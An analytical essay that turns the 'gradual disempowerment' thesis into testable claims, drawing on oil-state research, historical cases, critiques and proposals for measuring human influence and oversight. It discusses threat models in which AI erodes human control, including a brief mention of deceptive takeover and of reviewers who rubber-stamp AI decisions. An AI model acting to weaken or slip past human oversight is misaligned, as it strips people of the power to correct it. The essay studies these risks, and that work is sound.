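# Turning gradual disempowerment from a warning into a research program

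## What the 2025 paper claimed and what it asked researchers to do

Gradual disempowerment is the loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state through many separate decisions to rely on artificial intelligence (AI) instead of people. Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas, Nora Ammann, Deger Turan, David Krueger and David Duvenaud introduced the idea under that name in January 2025. Their paper, *Gradual Disempowerment*, argued that people could lose control of their civilization even if AI improved only in small steps and no AI system ever made a coordinated bid for power.

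In July 2025 they presented a shorter version, *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, at the International Conference on Machine Learning, one of the largest meetings in the field. The conference uses the label "Position" for papers that argue for a view. The label fits both versions, which contain no experiments or new data. Interest has since spread beyond machine learning. In October 2026, CBS News reported in *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* that researchers think the time to prepare is now. Whether anyone can study the problem, as well as warn about it, depends on exactly what the six authors claimed.

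Most research on existential risk from AI (the danger that it ends humanity or permanently ruins its prospects) concerns two scenarios other than gradual disempowerment. In one, people misuse AI, for example to make a biological weapon. In the other, an AI system with its own goals suddenly tries to seize power, perhaps after a period of deception. Researchers who worry about a sudden takeover try to build aligned AI, which does what the person or organization it works for wants, and to detect misaligned systems. In gradual disempowerment, there may be no misaligned system to detect. Even if every AI follows its instructions and every firm or ministry that adopts one benefits, the combined effect of these adoptions can still leave people with little say. The authors therefore hold that aligning individual systems is not sufficient.

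*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) treats this scenario as a kind of "loss of control", a phrase that AI companies use more narrowly. Meta uses it for failures to understand and oversee AI systems. xAI tests its models for tendencies that might make loss of control more likely, such as deception and sycophancy. A model could pass all of those tests and still replace workers whose labor gave them leverage.

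### The argument, step by step

The argument starts from the claim that markets and governments today mostly produce outcomes people want. Kulveit and colleagues trace this to two causes. One is explicit control, the formal ways people steer institutions, such as voting and consumer choice. The other is implicit alignment, the tendency of institutions to serve people because they need people's work, taxes and cooperation. For example, a government that wants revenue needs citizens who are healthy and educated enough to earn a living, even if nobody votes for that. Kulveit and colleagues say implicit alignment is hard to notice because no one has ever seen a society without it.

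"Gradual Disempowerment" acknowledges that institutions have not always been kind. States have seized property, revoked rights and driven people to genocide. But even the worst regimes depended on people, so people kept some influence over them, and regimes that could not support basic human needs eventually collapsed. This dependence has limited how badly institutions could treat people, and the rest of the argument is about what happens if AI removes it.

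Next, AI starts to replace people in work, decision-making, art and even companionship, because it offers cheaper or better alternatives and decision-makers at every level feel pressure to use them. *Gradual disempowerment*, a problem profile by the career advice organization 80,000 Hours, gives two examples of how harmless this looks at the start. A financial firm's AI trading systems beat human traders, and a politician wins an election with AI advisers. These early adopters gain power, and their rivals copy them. Kulveit and colleagues add that those who resist will eventually lose their place to those who do not.

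The authors expect both ties, including the explicit one, to weaken as institutions need people less. An example from each of the three systems shows how.

- In the economy, a corporate board might overrule its AI and watch the share price plunge, because the AI's strategy really was better. The directors keep their formal authority but can no longer afford to use it.
- In culture, media companies might use AI to make more and more addictive material, which changes what audiences want and in time how they vote.
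- A state that lives mainly on taxes from AI profits has little incentive to give its citizens representation, a worry for which states that live on oil revenue offer a partial precedent.

The paper also claims that where institutions already reward outcomes that are bad for people, AI systems may pursue those rewards more effectively than people did. A company with an incentive to sell something harmful, for example, would get better at selling it. This could happen even if no workers were replaced, which matters for anyone designing a study.

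The paper's next claim is mutual reinforcement, meaning that loss of influence in one system speeds the loss in others. Suppose people notice their economic position slipping and try to protect it through law and public attitudes. Companies that profit from automation have the motive and the money to push both the other way, and each success brings them more money. The paper uses mutual reinforcement to answer the obvious objection that people would see what was happening and stop it. The claim matters because if the three systems were independent, people could use the one they still controlled to repair the other two.

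In the last step of the argument, Kulveit and colleagues describe the loss of influence as "effectively irreversible", but a large loss is not necessarily permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) uses a more exact standard, under which disempowerment is permanent only if people lose meaningful influence and no realistic means of restoring it remains. It rates human agency from 0 (no meaningful influence) to 1 (strong influence) and treats the probability of permanent loss as a separate quantity, so a society could score near 0 today and still have a fair chance of recovery. The score also depends on value judgments about which forms of influence matter and whose interests count.

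In relative disempowerment, people lose influence but may still live well. In absolute disempowerment, they also lose basic freedom, security or the means to live. "Gradual Disempowerment" argues that the process could end in extinction, because human flourishing takes a large share of the world's resources and people without influence could not defend that share. 80,000 Hours notes that some milder versions could look like a utopia under benevolent AI management, and that a reader might reasonably deny that these are catastrophes. Figures on income and life expectancy would reveal absolute disempowerment, but they could rise throughout relative disempowerment.

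The sharpest objection to the whole chain is sociological. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026), a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects that all the feedback in the account runs one way, with each loss of influence producing more loss and nothing counteracting it. He expects conflict, organized movements against AI, countries that diverge from one another, and reversals, as in earlier periods of technological change. He slightly overstates his case when he says that the scenario has society sliding toward catastrophe without meaningful opposition, since Kulveit and colleagues discuss resistance and explain why they expect it to fail. But they don't estimate how strong the resistance would be compared with the pressure to automate, and their conclusion depends on that comparison.

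### Earlier versions of the idea

Christiano (2019) had already described a slow loss of control in *What failure looks like*. He imagined AI that is very good at reaching goals people can easily measure, such as profit or reported life satisfaction, and much worse at achieving what those measures stand for. Human reasoning gradually becomes unable to compete, people grow richer for a while, and there may be no single moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong. He called this "going out with a whimper". The second half of his essay, about AI systems that seek influence for themselves, is closer to the takeover story.

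Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, described a scenario called a "production web", in which fully automated companies supply one another and need nothing from outside. Their analysis has four steps. First, AI spreads while it helps its users. Second, competition pushes institutions to hand over control, because automated firms act faster and prefer to deal with other automated firms. Third, people fail to agree on when to slow down. Fourth, once the companies can meet all their needs from one another, they have no incentive from production or consumption to protect human well-being. This last step applies the idea of implicit alignment to the economy without using the term. Kulveit and colleagues extended the idea to culture and the state.

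The idea closest to gradual disempowerment is the accumulative risk hypothesis in Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024). It holds that a series of smaller AI-driven disruptions weakens society's resilience over time "until a triggering event causes unrecoverable collapse". Kasirzadeh contrasts this with the "decisive" hypothesis of one abrupt, overwhelming event. The 2025 scenario requires neither a trigger nor a collapse, so it calls for different measurements. Researchers who follow Kasirzadeh would look for fragility, and could borrow methods from the study of financial crises or power grids. But gradual disempowerment could proceed in a society that is stable, productive and not fragile.

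### What the authors asked for

Kulveit and colleagues proposed four kinds of response, which 80,000 Hours summarizes with examples. The first is to develop metrics for human and AI influence in each system, with plans for spotting warning signs. The second is to limit AI influence through rules that require human oversight, progressive taxes on revenue from AI, and cultural norms that favor human agency. The third is to strengthen human influence with more robust democratic procedures, AI systems that people can understand, and AI delegates that represent a person's interests while staying competitive with other AIs. The fourth is system-wide alignment, sometimes called "ecosystem alignment", which means working out how to keep a whole civilization of people, institutions and AI systems serving human values.

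These proposals are at very different stages. A legislature could pass a tax on AI revenue next year, but nobody knows what a solution to system-wide alignment would look like, and the field that would study it doesn't exist yet. The proposed limits on AI also conflict with the paper's own argument, because requiring human oversight would make a country slower and raise its costs, and the authors expect such countries to lose out to competitors.

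The paper also set out three research questions, which *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) repeats as priorities. They are how to distinguish AI that extends people's abilities from AI that displaces their influence, where the thresholds lie beyond which human influence is critically compromised, and how well various interventions work. The first question has to be answered before the others, because a researcher who cannot make that distinction can neither locate a threshold nor say whether an intervention helped. A count of hospitals that use AI, for example, would not distinguish a doctor who reads scans with an AI's help from one who signs whatever the AI concludes. The June 2026 paper, published seventeen months after the original argument, adds that even within military AI the field still needs a formal framework that clearly defines gradual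 disempowerment.

Kulveit and colleagues acknowledged that "no one has a concrete plausible plan for stopping gradual human disempowerment". 80,000 Hours reached a similar view. It is very uncertain how likely the scenarios are and which interventions would be best, and it recommends more research before much else.

### Douglas's list of projects

Raymond Douglas's forum post *Gradual Disempowerment: Concrete Research Projects* (29 May 2025) contains the most detailed set of requests. Douglas thought a motivated undergraduate could make useful progress on many of the projects in 10 to 20 hours, and he promised to comment on the first ten one-page plans he received.

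Several of the projects are conceptual. Douglas asked for research on how gradual disempowerment would interact with other dangers that arrive at the same time. His example is a single nationalized AI laboratory, which might reduce racing between companies, and with it the risk of misaligned AI, but might also make a coup easier and weaken citizens relative to the state. He also asked for the best versions of the main counterarguments and the assumptions each one needs. These include the claims that people can keep pace with AIs by copying their strategies, much as an investor buys an index fund, that aligned AI will solve the problem, and that total wealth will grow faster than the human share of it shrinks. Finally, he asked for descriptions of futures that are both good and feasible, because it is hard to say what an intervention should aim at without them.

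He thought many readers had reduced the paper to a point about competition, and he wanted that corrected. Society already contains patterns that spread their own influence without any competitor, and a technology can make people self-destructive without giving anyone an advantage, as some drugs do. If he is right, regulating competition would be only part of a solution. But the misreading is understandable, because the paper itself relies heavily on competitive pressure.

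The social-science projects look more like ordinary research. Douglas does not expect property rights, currency or legal rights to hold by default, though many people reject the argument because they think these will hold and keep people influential. He complained that existing models tend to take them as given, and he proposed studying when such institutions have failed in the past and what keeps them stable now. The historical parallels he suggested were the Meiji Restoration in Japan, the East India Company's rule in India, the fairly bloodless decline of the British aristocracy, and Norway, which has oil wealth but does not behave like a typical oil state. He also suggested studying technologies that may have shifted power, from the printing press to recommendation algorithms.

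Developing indicators was the project Douglas most wished he could do himself, though he admitted he was making no effort to do it. The work includes choosing which features of the world to track, forecasting them, assembling a balanced set, and allowing for what is important but hard to measure. It must also deal with Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop being informative once people aim at it. Governments are an awkward audience for these indicators because they may gain from a decline in human influence.

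On the technical side, Douglas pointed to simulations of hundreds of interacting AI agents, which could show how ideas spread among AIs and whether groups of them can escape a bad but stable arrangement. He asked for tests that score how well an AI works with a person, to give developers a reason to build AI that complements people. The most ambitious proposal is a formal theory of "hierarchical agency", meaning wholes and parts that both have goals and influence each other, as a state and its citizens do. He expected this theory to be so hard to develop that people may have to wait for AI to help.

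### Four tests of a research program

Work on gradual disempowerment has to meet four tests to count as a research program and not just a good list of projects. It could meet only some of them.

A research program needs indicators, quantities tracked over time that show how much influence people have. It also needs claims that could prove false, such as "governments that depend less on taxing their citizens become less responsive to them", which Norway is an obvious place to check. "Institutions will drift away from human interests" is too vague to test unless someone specifies which institutions, how far and by when. Finally, the program needs interventions that someone can try in one place and withhold in another, then compare the results. That is possible for a human-oversight rule in a government agency, but very difficult for the alignment of a civilization.

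The fourth test is accumulation, meaning that studies use one another's results. One team might adopt another's indicator, find that it misses something, and fix it, or a modeler might replace a guessed number with a measured one. A field can produce many papers without accumulation if each one starts again from the January 2025 argument.

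## Turning the causal story into claims that could prove false

Nobody can test the 2025 argument as a whole, because it joins claims about economics, politics and culture, and evidence for one is not evidence for the rest. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, complains that accounts of AI catastrophe rarely trace the steps by which today's systems would lead to the harm described. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* breaks the path to permanent disempowerment into steps for this reason. Heavy reliance on AI would establish only the first step, because people might still be able to overrule the systems, replace them or change the rules.

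Kulveit and colleagues' argument has five links. In the table, an institution is responsive if its decisions change when people's needs or wishes change.

| Link | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Institutions respond to people because they need them | States that gain a large income involving few of their people become less responsive than similar states | States gain such an income and stay as responsive as before, or treat groups they do not need just as well |
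| AI removes the need | Output, tax revenue and security hold up while people do less and less of the work | People keep moving into work that institutions cannot do without, as they did after earlier automation |
| Responsiveness then falls | Agencies and firms that automate early begin to ignore the people they affect, and late adopters do so later | Responsiveness lasts for decades after the need has gone, because laws, elections or habits sustain it |
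| The fall spreads between systems | A loss in one system comes first and predicts losses in the others | The other systems repair the loss, for instance when voters win lasting protection for workers |
| Nobody can reverse it | Institutions try to take functions back from AI and fail, or find that the cost of doing so keeps rising | An institution takes back an important function at a bearable cost |

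A chain like this is less likely than any of its links. Someone who gives each link an 80 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give the whole chain about 33 percent. But the harm would start well before the last link. If institutions no longer need people because of AI and stop responding to them, people have lost something important even if they could later win it back.

The paper's claim that AI may pursue existing bad incentives more effectively is not part of the causal chain, so evidence that AI is not replacing people would not weaken it.

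### What oil revenue does to governments

Only the claim that institutions respond to people because they need them has a large research literature that predates the worry about AI. Political scientists have studied rentier states for decades. These states get income from sources such as oil, so they depend less on taxing their citizens. Kulveit and colleagues use such states as a precedent without mentioning that researchers disagree about whether oil makes governments less responsive.

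The standard statistical test is Ross's *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001). The case studies he drew on mixed several explanations, so he first had to work out what the theory was, and he distinguished three explanations.

- The rentier effect works through money. A government with oil revenue can tax people lightly, and people who pay little tax are less likely to demand a say. It can also spend on patronage, and it can keep independent businesses and civic groups from forming.
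- In the repression effect, people want democracy as much as anyone else does, but the government can afford more soldiers and police to hold them down.
- The modernization effect works through society. Growth that comes from oil does not require a large, educated and specialized workforce, so the country never develops the kind of workers who can organize and bargain with an elite.

The idea that taxes produce demands for representation comes from early modern England and France, where rulers who wanted more revenue had to bargain for it. Some specialists doubt that the idea applies elsewhere. Ross cites John Waterbury, who found little evidence for it in the Middle East. Heavy taxes there led to revolts, especially in the countryside, but these did not turn into pressure for democracy.

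To see whether oil mattered at all, Ross assembled data on 113 states from 1971 to 1997, which gave him 2,183 observations of one country in one year. He scored each country's political system from 0 to 10, with 10 the most democratic, and estimated this equation:

Regime(t) = a + b₁·Oil(t−5) + b₂·Minerals(t−5) + b₃·log Income(t−5) + b₄·Islam + b₅·OECD + b₆·Regime(t−5) + year effects

Oil is the value of fuel exports as a share of gross domestic product (GDP), and Minerals is the same for metals and ores. Islam is the Muslim share of the population, and OECD indicates whether a country belongs to that group of advanced industrial economies. The five-year gaps make it more likely that oil is affecting politics and not the reverse. Because the equation includes the country's score five years earlier, it mostly explains change in that score.

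The estimate for b₁ was about −0.035, so an extra ten percentage points of GDP in fuel exports was associated with a score about a third of a point lower five years later. For Kuwait, whose fuel exports came to 46 percent of GDP in 1995, this implies a score about 1.6 points lower than that of an otherwise identical country without oil. Minerals had a similar effect, and the pattern held outside the Middle East.

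Exports of farm products had no such effect, and this finding bears most directly on gradual disempowerment. Farming needs many workers and the money goes mostly to private sellers, whereas oil needs few workers and the money goes mostly to the state. We would expect this pattern if governments respond to people because they need them.

The evidence for Ross's three explanations was weaker than the evidence for the overall pattern. Developing World Politics' *The paradox of plenty and democracy* (2012) describes the support for them as tentative and reports Michael Watts's view that many of these effects come from how resources are centralized rather than from oil itself.

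Norway, an oil-rich democracy, does not refute Ross's result. Its fuel exports were about 13 percent of GDP, which by his estimate would lower its democracy score by roughly half a point. In the same equation, OECD membership is associated with a score about one and a half points higher. Norway was also a democracy long before it found oil.

Ross reports a more serious problem in a footnote. When he used fixed effects, a method that compares each country only with its own past, oil no longer had a statistically significant effect. Only income and the country's earlier score did.

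Ten years later this became the center of the dispute. Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, argued that a country's reliance on oil depends on more than its geology. Bad government could cause it by leaving a country with few other industries, so that oil makes up a large share of a small economy. Or some old, unmeasured feature of the country, such as weak courts, could cause both the bad government and the reliance on oil. The remedy is to compare countries with their own past, but a country's oil wealth may not change much in 27 years, so Haber and Menaldo built datasets that reach back to 1800. They found no systematic tendency for oil or minerals to make countries less democratic.

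In reply, Andersen and Ross found that oil began to hinder transitions to democracy only after the 1970s, when governments in developing countries took over their oil industries and captured profits that had gone to foreign companies. An average over two centuries would hide this change. O'Connor, Blanco and Nugent, in *Does Oil Hinder Democratic Development?*, then applied several time-series methods to three measures of democracy and civil liberty and found no robust long-run effect of oil income per person on any of them.

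Oil-rich countries tend to be less democratic, but researchers still disagree about whether oil is the cause. Oil states are therefore contested evidence that governments neglect people they don't need. The reply by Andersen and Ross suggests that research on AI would do better to ask who ends up with the money.

Retired people offer another possible test, besides oil. They do little paid work and no military service, yet many democracies spend heavily on them. A believer in implicit alignment has to explain why. The obvious explanation is that retired people vote, which would mean that explicit control can protect a group the state has little need for.

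The link also needs a clearer definition of "respond." Kulveit and colleagues treat public schooling as something states provided because they needed capable citizens. But in one of the studies they cite for this, the political scientist Agustina Paglayan argues that many states built school systems to teach obedience after outbreaks of mass violence. A state that needs people has reason to invest in them, but it may do so to make them easier to rule.

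### From oil revenue to AI revenue

No state yet gets most of its income from AI profits, so the comparison is about a possible future. Hazem Beblawi's definition of a rentier state, which Ross quotes, is a useful checklist: the income comes from foreigners, it goes directly to the state, and only a few people help generate it.

An AI economy could fit the last condition better than oil does, since a highly automated industry might employ almost nobody, but it fits the others badly. Much of the money would come from domestic customers, and private companies would hold it before any government taxed it. Those companies can lobby and can threaten to move elsewhere, whereas an oil field cannot be moved. A government that lived on their taxes might become very responsive to a handful of firms, unlike the oil ruler who answers to nobody, so researchers would look for different evidence, such as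 lobbying records and tax concessions. If a government nationalized its AI industry, the oil comparison would fit much better.

The starting point also differs. Much of the oil research is about why authoritarian countries fail to become democratic. AI revenue may arrive first in rich countries, many of them long-established democracies, where the question is whether democracy would decay. Norway is a closer comparison than Kuwait, but it is only one country.

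In another respect, the comparison with oil states may understate the danger, because an oil state still needs people to guard it. Iran's government spent much of its oil wealth on the military, and a revolution still overthrew it in 1979. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could replace soldiers and police as well as taxpayers.

The modernization effect applies only partly to AI, which is arriving in countries that already have the broad skilled workforce many oil states never built. But firms and individuals who expect automation have less reason to pay for training, so a workforce's skills could decline over a generation. Researchers could use enrollment figures and training budgets to check whether this is happening long before anything changed in politics.

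### Aristocrats who kept their land

In a 2025 essay, Beren Millidge argued that owning capital is not enough to hold on to power when technology makes an economy grow quickly. His example is the English landed aristocracy, which entered the industrial revolution in a very strong position and lost power to entrepreneurs. Kulveit and colleagues cite the essay against the view, held by some, that if AI creates enormous wealth, ordinary people who own part of it will keep some influence even without jobs.

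Political power shifted from aristocratic families to people with newer, larger fortunes, though most of the families never had their estates confiscated. Landowners still held most of the seats in Parliament in 1846, when it repealed the Corn Laws, the tariffs on imported grain that had propped up their incomes. The 2025 paper predicts something close to this for everyone, with people formally controlling institutions that act against their economic interests.

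The case of the aristocrats can refute the claim that secure property always preserves influence, but it can't show how often property fails to protect its owners, and Millidge picked it because of how it came out. Prussia's landed nobility, the Junkers, by contrast, kept a strong hold on the army and the state through decades of rapid industrial growth. For a fair study, researchers would start with a list of landed elites that faced industrialization, chosen without regard to what became of them, and look for what separated those that lost power early from those that kept it.

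The parallel is also limited because the aristocrats lost power to other people. Power passed first to factory owners, who still needed workers, and later to a much wider electorate, so some people lost influence while most gained it. The aristocrats experienced relative disempowerment and remained fairly comfortable. The case provides no evidence about whether people could experience absolute disempowerment.

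### The links that depend on AI

The other four links concern things that have not happened yet or have only begun. Researchers can still decide in advance what they would count as evidence, though each link has a pitfall.

The claim that AI will remove the need for people depends partly on AI being different from earlier automation. Kulveit and colleagues report that labor has received about 60 percent of US GDP for more than a century. They use the figure to show how much the economy still relies on people, but it also shows that a century of automation did not make workers less necessary. They argue that earlier machines took over particular tasks, while AI may take over nearly all mental work, including the jobs that displaced workers would otherwise move into. Researchers can test this by tracking whether people displaced by AI find new work at similar pay. If they do, the economy still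 needs them, but in different jobs. A fall in labor's share of GDP would be weaker evidence that AI is removing the need for people, because the share can also fall when employers gain bargaining power for reasons unrelated to AI.

States rely on people to pay taxes, serve as soldiers and officials, and obey the law day to day. AI could end one kind of reliance and leave the others in place for decades.

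States may not become less responsive to people just because they need them less, since removing a cause does not always remove its effect. The 2025 paper says that states extended political rights partly because they needed motivated armies drawn from the whole population. The United States stopped drafting soldiers in 1973, and France and Spain ended conscription around 2000. None of them took the vote away from the young men it no longer drafted. This is a weak test, since those states still needed people's work and taxes, but it shows that a right can outlive one of the reasons for granting it. Defenders of the causal story can reply that the decline takes longer, but that reply is reasonable only if they say beforehand how long.

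Researchers would struggle to test whether a loss of human influence spreads from one system to another, because AI could cause the loss in each system directly. Kulveit and colleagues claim that the systems reinforce one another, but also that AI gives companies, governments and audiences separate reasons to rely less on people. If people lost influence in all three at once, an observer could not tell whether the loss had spread or AI had caused it separately in each. Researchers would need places where AI transformed one system years before the others, perhaps a region where it took over the main industry while local government and media stayed much as they were.

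The paper's treatment of remedies raises another problem. If a government does not share out the wealth from AI, people lose economic influence. If it does, the paper warns, they come to depend on its payments, and the state gains leverage over them. Both could well be true, but if every policy counts as a route to disempowerment, no policy result can be evidence against the theory. Researchers could still test the claim about payments on its own, by checking whether people who receive large unconditional payments from the state vote less, complain less or get worse treatment from officials than similar people who don't.

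Irreversibility is the hardest link to test, because by the time it was fully confirmed, it would be too late to act. Researchers can already measure the cost of going back, such as what a tax office would have to spend to do a year's assessments without its AI. They can also use formal models to explore where a point of no return might lie. Laurie Brand, one of Ross's sources, found that pressure for political representation in Jordan grew in the 1980s, after foreign aid and money sent home by workers abroad had dropped. This suggests that people's demands can revive when outside money declines, but there is no reason to expect AI to decline in the same way.

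### Resistance and the pace of change

The objection that nothing in the account counteracts the loss of influence applies to every link in the chain. In his August 2026 critique, Jedlička traces the omission to technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and society has to adapt. In a weaker version, society also influences technology, but technology still has the larger role. He prefers an image from the historian Alex Roland, in which an invention opens a door and people decide whether to walk through it.

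His historical evidence starts with the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and the Swing rioters, who smashed threshing machines in the early 1830s. His present-day examples are hunger strikes against AI companies, attempts to corrupt AI training data, and the screenwriters' strike of 2023. Many of the workers now under threat are skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organize than weavers were. He also objects to the paper's phrase "global and permanent". The European Union, China and the United States have different institutions and are regulating AI differently, so he expects their paths to diverge.

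Some of these examples count against Jedlička. He admits that the machine-breaking had little lasting direct effect, and that current protests are too small to stop the spread of AI. The screenwriters support his case better, because they won contract terms that limit how studios use AI. He also expects AI to gain defenders, including people whose jobs depend on it and people who grow attached to AI companions. And he accepts that a failed revolt can strengthen the existing order, so the existence of conflict isn't enough to predict who will win.

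Kulveit and colleagues give several reasons to think resistance could fail. During relative disempowerment, the economy may be booming and public services improving, so people may not see what they are losing. Rules that protect human roles cost money, and the more they cost, the harder companies will work to get around them. The starkest reason is that automated security forces would give governments much less to fear from police and soldiers, who have always been able to refuse an order or stand aside while someone else overthrew the government. With AI surveillance as well, a government might break up a protest movement before it grew.

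These reasons apply at different times. Automated police matter late in the process. Strikes and elections work best early, while employers and politicians still need people. A movement that started soon enough might prevent the conditions under which it would later fail. Neither side has shown whether the movement or those conditions would come first, and their disagreement depends on the answer. Researchers could make progress by collecting cases of labor disputes over AI and recording how much of the strikers' work AI could already do at the time. If easily replaced workers win as often as others, that would be evidence against the paper's pessimism.

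Jedlička's alternative is not easy to test either. In his account, people may bond with AI or rebel against it, and a rebellion may succeed or entrench what it attacked. He acknowledges that he has not built a predictive model and that events could follow the gradual scenario for a long time before unrest suddenly interrupted it. Decades of quiet decline would therefore be compatible with his view as well.

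How long the early period lasts depends on how fast institutions adopt AI. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly. But they think the pace of social change will depend more on how fast people and organizations change than on progress in AI itself. They too criticize technological determinism, by which they mean the belief that superintelligent AI will transform society on its own and overcome every obstacle. They think many heads of AI companies and some of the industry's strongest critics hold this belief.

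If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that AI will spread slowly, people have longer to measure the process and organize against it. They could still end up disempowered, because the 2025 argument doesn't depend on AI spreading quickly. In their earlier essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor compared AI with electricity and the internet. Electricity took decades to spread through factories and homes, but by the end they could not practically do without it.

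Kapoor and colleagues also have some evidence about whether AI is removing the need for people. They see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. In their first trials of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers that leading AI agents produced. If the gap lasts, institutions will keep needing people for judgment, which gives people some protection against disempowerment. If repeated trials show the gap closing, people are losing that protection.

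They want to find the bottlenecks that hold back AI's benefits and ask how to ease them. In medicine, for example, they ask whether computer simulation could speed up drug testing. For anyone who studies gradual disempowerment, these plans raise the question of which bottlenecks are only delays and which are people with the authority to refuse. Removing one of those people reduces human influence even when the result is better medicine.

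### When extra mechanisms help a theory

Some readers who take AI risk seriously can't tell what the theory claims. In the comments under Douglas's list of projects, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt questioned the proposal to build AI that complements people. He thought the forces in question would apply almost as strongly if AI companies kept most of the control. He added that he could not form a coherent model of gradual disempowerment that made sense to him and matched the paper's claims, though he acknowledged that he might be missing something.

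This complaint is more basic than a doubt about any single link, because no observation can count against a theory if careful readers cannot work out what it predicts. Douglas replied that the two of them probably differed in deeper assumptions, and that he put more weight on AI's effects on society. His post already contained the closest thing to a full answer, which is that competition is only part of the mechanism.

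That answer makes the theory richer but also harder to test. Imre Lakatos, a twentieth-century philosopher of science, described when such additions are legitimate. He observed that scientists seldom abandon a theory at the first bad result and usually adjust the assumptions around it. When Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit, astronomers kept Newton's theory and supposed that an unseen planet was pulling on it. They calculated where the planet should be, and observers found Neptune there. Astronomers later proposed another unseen planet, Vulcan, to explain Mercury's orbit, but nobody ever found it. Lakatos called a research program progressive if its adjustments predict new facts and some of those predictions come true, and degenerating if the adjustments only explain away failures.

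In the oil dispute, Andersen and Ross defended the oil theory by adding that the effect began when governments captured the profits. Taken alone, that addition could be an excuse for a bad result, but it also has two implications that researchers can check. Countries that took over their oil early, as Mexico did in 1938, should show the effect early, and countries where foreign firms kept most of the profit should not show it at all.

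We can test Douglas's extra mechanisms in the same way. If competition is only part of the cause, organizations without rivals, such as licensing offices, should also hand decisions to AI and become less responsive. If these offices give up human judgment about as fast as companies in crowded markets, something besides competition is driving the change. If they do so much more slowly, competition explains most of the process, and regulating it would solve more of the problem than Douglas expects. He suggested a similar exercise himself, in which we imagine a single world government powerful enough to regulate competition and ask which parts of the problem would remain.

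The additions would start to protect the theory from being proved false if its supporters used competition to explain every loss of influence in a crowded market, culture to explain every loss outside one, and delay to explain every case where people lost nothing. Resistance could become the same kind of excuse. Supporters can avoid this by committing early to a forecast, for example that strikes over AI will succeed less often as AI becomes able to do more of the strikers' work. If such strikes kept succeeding for ten years, supporters would have to give up the forecast or change the theory.

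## Measuring human influence rather than AI adoption

Suppose a programmer lets AI write all of her code. She may have gained power, because she can build in a week what used to take a team months, and she still decides what to build. Or she may have lost it, because she no longer understands her own program and approves whatever the AI produces. A survey of how much code AI writes would record 100 percent in both cases.

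*A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, a post on the forum LessWrong, raises this objection to many proposed measures, using AI-written code as an example, and adds that many people will see heavy use as good news. Researchers can still use adoption figures to decide where to look, since people don't lose influence to AI in an office that doesn't use it. The post suggests adding interviews and other social research on the people who use AI in a particular job or industry.

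A deeper difficulty, which Kulveit and colleagues admit, is that there is no outside reference point for how well a society serves its people. Researchers have no healthy civilization to compare ours with, and the people who would have to judge grew up inside the institutions they are judging. If AI-made media changed what people wanted, a society could satisfy its members better every year while they had less and less say in its direction.

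Researchers can avoid part of this problem by measuring change instead of an absolute level. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* suggests that studies that follow the same systems over time might detect disempowerment before its worst effects. Such studies would still need a quantity to track.

### What people can predict and what they report

The post lists three signs of disempowerment that do not depend on AI adoption: people become less able to predict what a system will do, report that they have lost power, or approve AI decisions without really checking them.

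The prediction test comes from interpretability research, which studies how AI models work. A person sees an input and guesses what the model will do with it, and the more often they are right, the better they understand the model. Researchers could run the same test in a benefits office by showing caseworkers invented claims and asking them what the system will decide. The post's example is an artist, who has power over a medium if she can realize a particular vision in it. Making art by prompting current AI is closer to curation, because she mostly picks from what it produces.

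A commenter on the post compares musical instruments with software that lets a user shape sound waves directly. The software can produce any sound, but most people would make far better music on a piano, where they can tell what each key will do.

People can predict an outcome without being able to influence it. A prisoner may know the guards' routine to the minute but have no power to change it, while a couple who hire an architect can reject her drawings even though they couldn't predict them. Loss of predictability therefore matters most where people cannot refuse the result.

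Asking people whether they feel in control is easier, but the control they report may rise with AI adoption. *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (2026) links how people use AI to the agency they think they gain from it. If people use AI most where it makes them feel capable, heavy users will tend to report more power, whether or not they have more influence.

People's accounts of how AI affects their agency can be mixed. In *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), published by the nonprofit institute RAND, RAND policy researcher Benjamin Boudreaux says that in many ways his agency has grown with AI, because he can now build apps and simulations. But he also sets out his own ideas before he asks a model anything, because he worries that he will accept whatever it gives him. Surveying him only on whether AI had made him more capable would miss this worry. Researchers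 can also study behavior directly. For example, *Who's in Charge?* (2026) searches real AI conversations for situational disempowerment.

### Planted errors and rubber-stamping

Many organizations reassure the public by saying that a person approves the AI's decisions. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) calls this "fictional human oversight" when that person cannot exercise independent judgment. The reviewer may lack the time, expertise, evidence, authority or incentive to object. The paper recommends that organizations stop treating a reviewer's presence as proof of control and explicitly test what the reviewer can do.

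Workload is one reason to expect failures. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes case-by-case approval as the strongest form of human control but also the slowest, and warns that it turns into rubber-stamping when volume is high. Another reason is that seeing a wrong answer from an AI can make experts less accurate, as the same work reports for dermatologists.

Boudreaux suggests tracking how often people override an AI's recommendations. Overrides are easy to count but hard to interpret. If an AI gets 20 of every 1,000 cases wrong, a perfect reviewer overrides 20 and a rubber-stamper overrides none. If a better AI gets only 2 wrong, the perfect reviewer overrides 2, and the two reviewers become much harder to tell apart. Override rates should therefore fall as AI improves, even if every reviewer stays alert.

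Planted errors solve this problem, because the tester decides how many there are and knows the right answers. The post proposes sending reviewers examples they should flag and seeing whether they do. Airports already do this with software that inserts images of weapons into X-ray scans of real bags to check that screeners are paying attention.

The test also has to include sound decisions, because a reviewer who rejects everything would catch every planted error but be useless. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) explains that people and AI do best together when the person steps in on wrong outputs and trusts the system where it works well.

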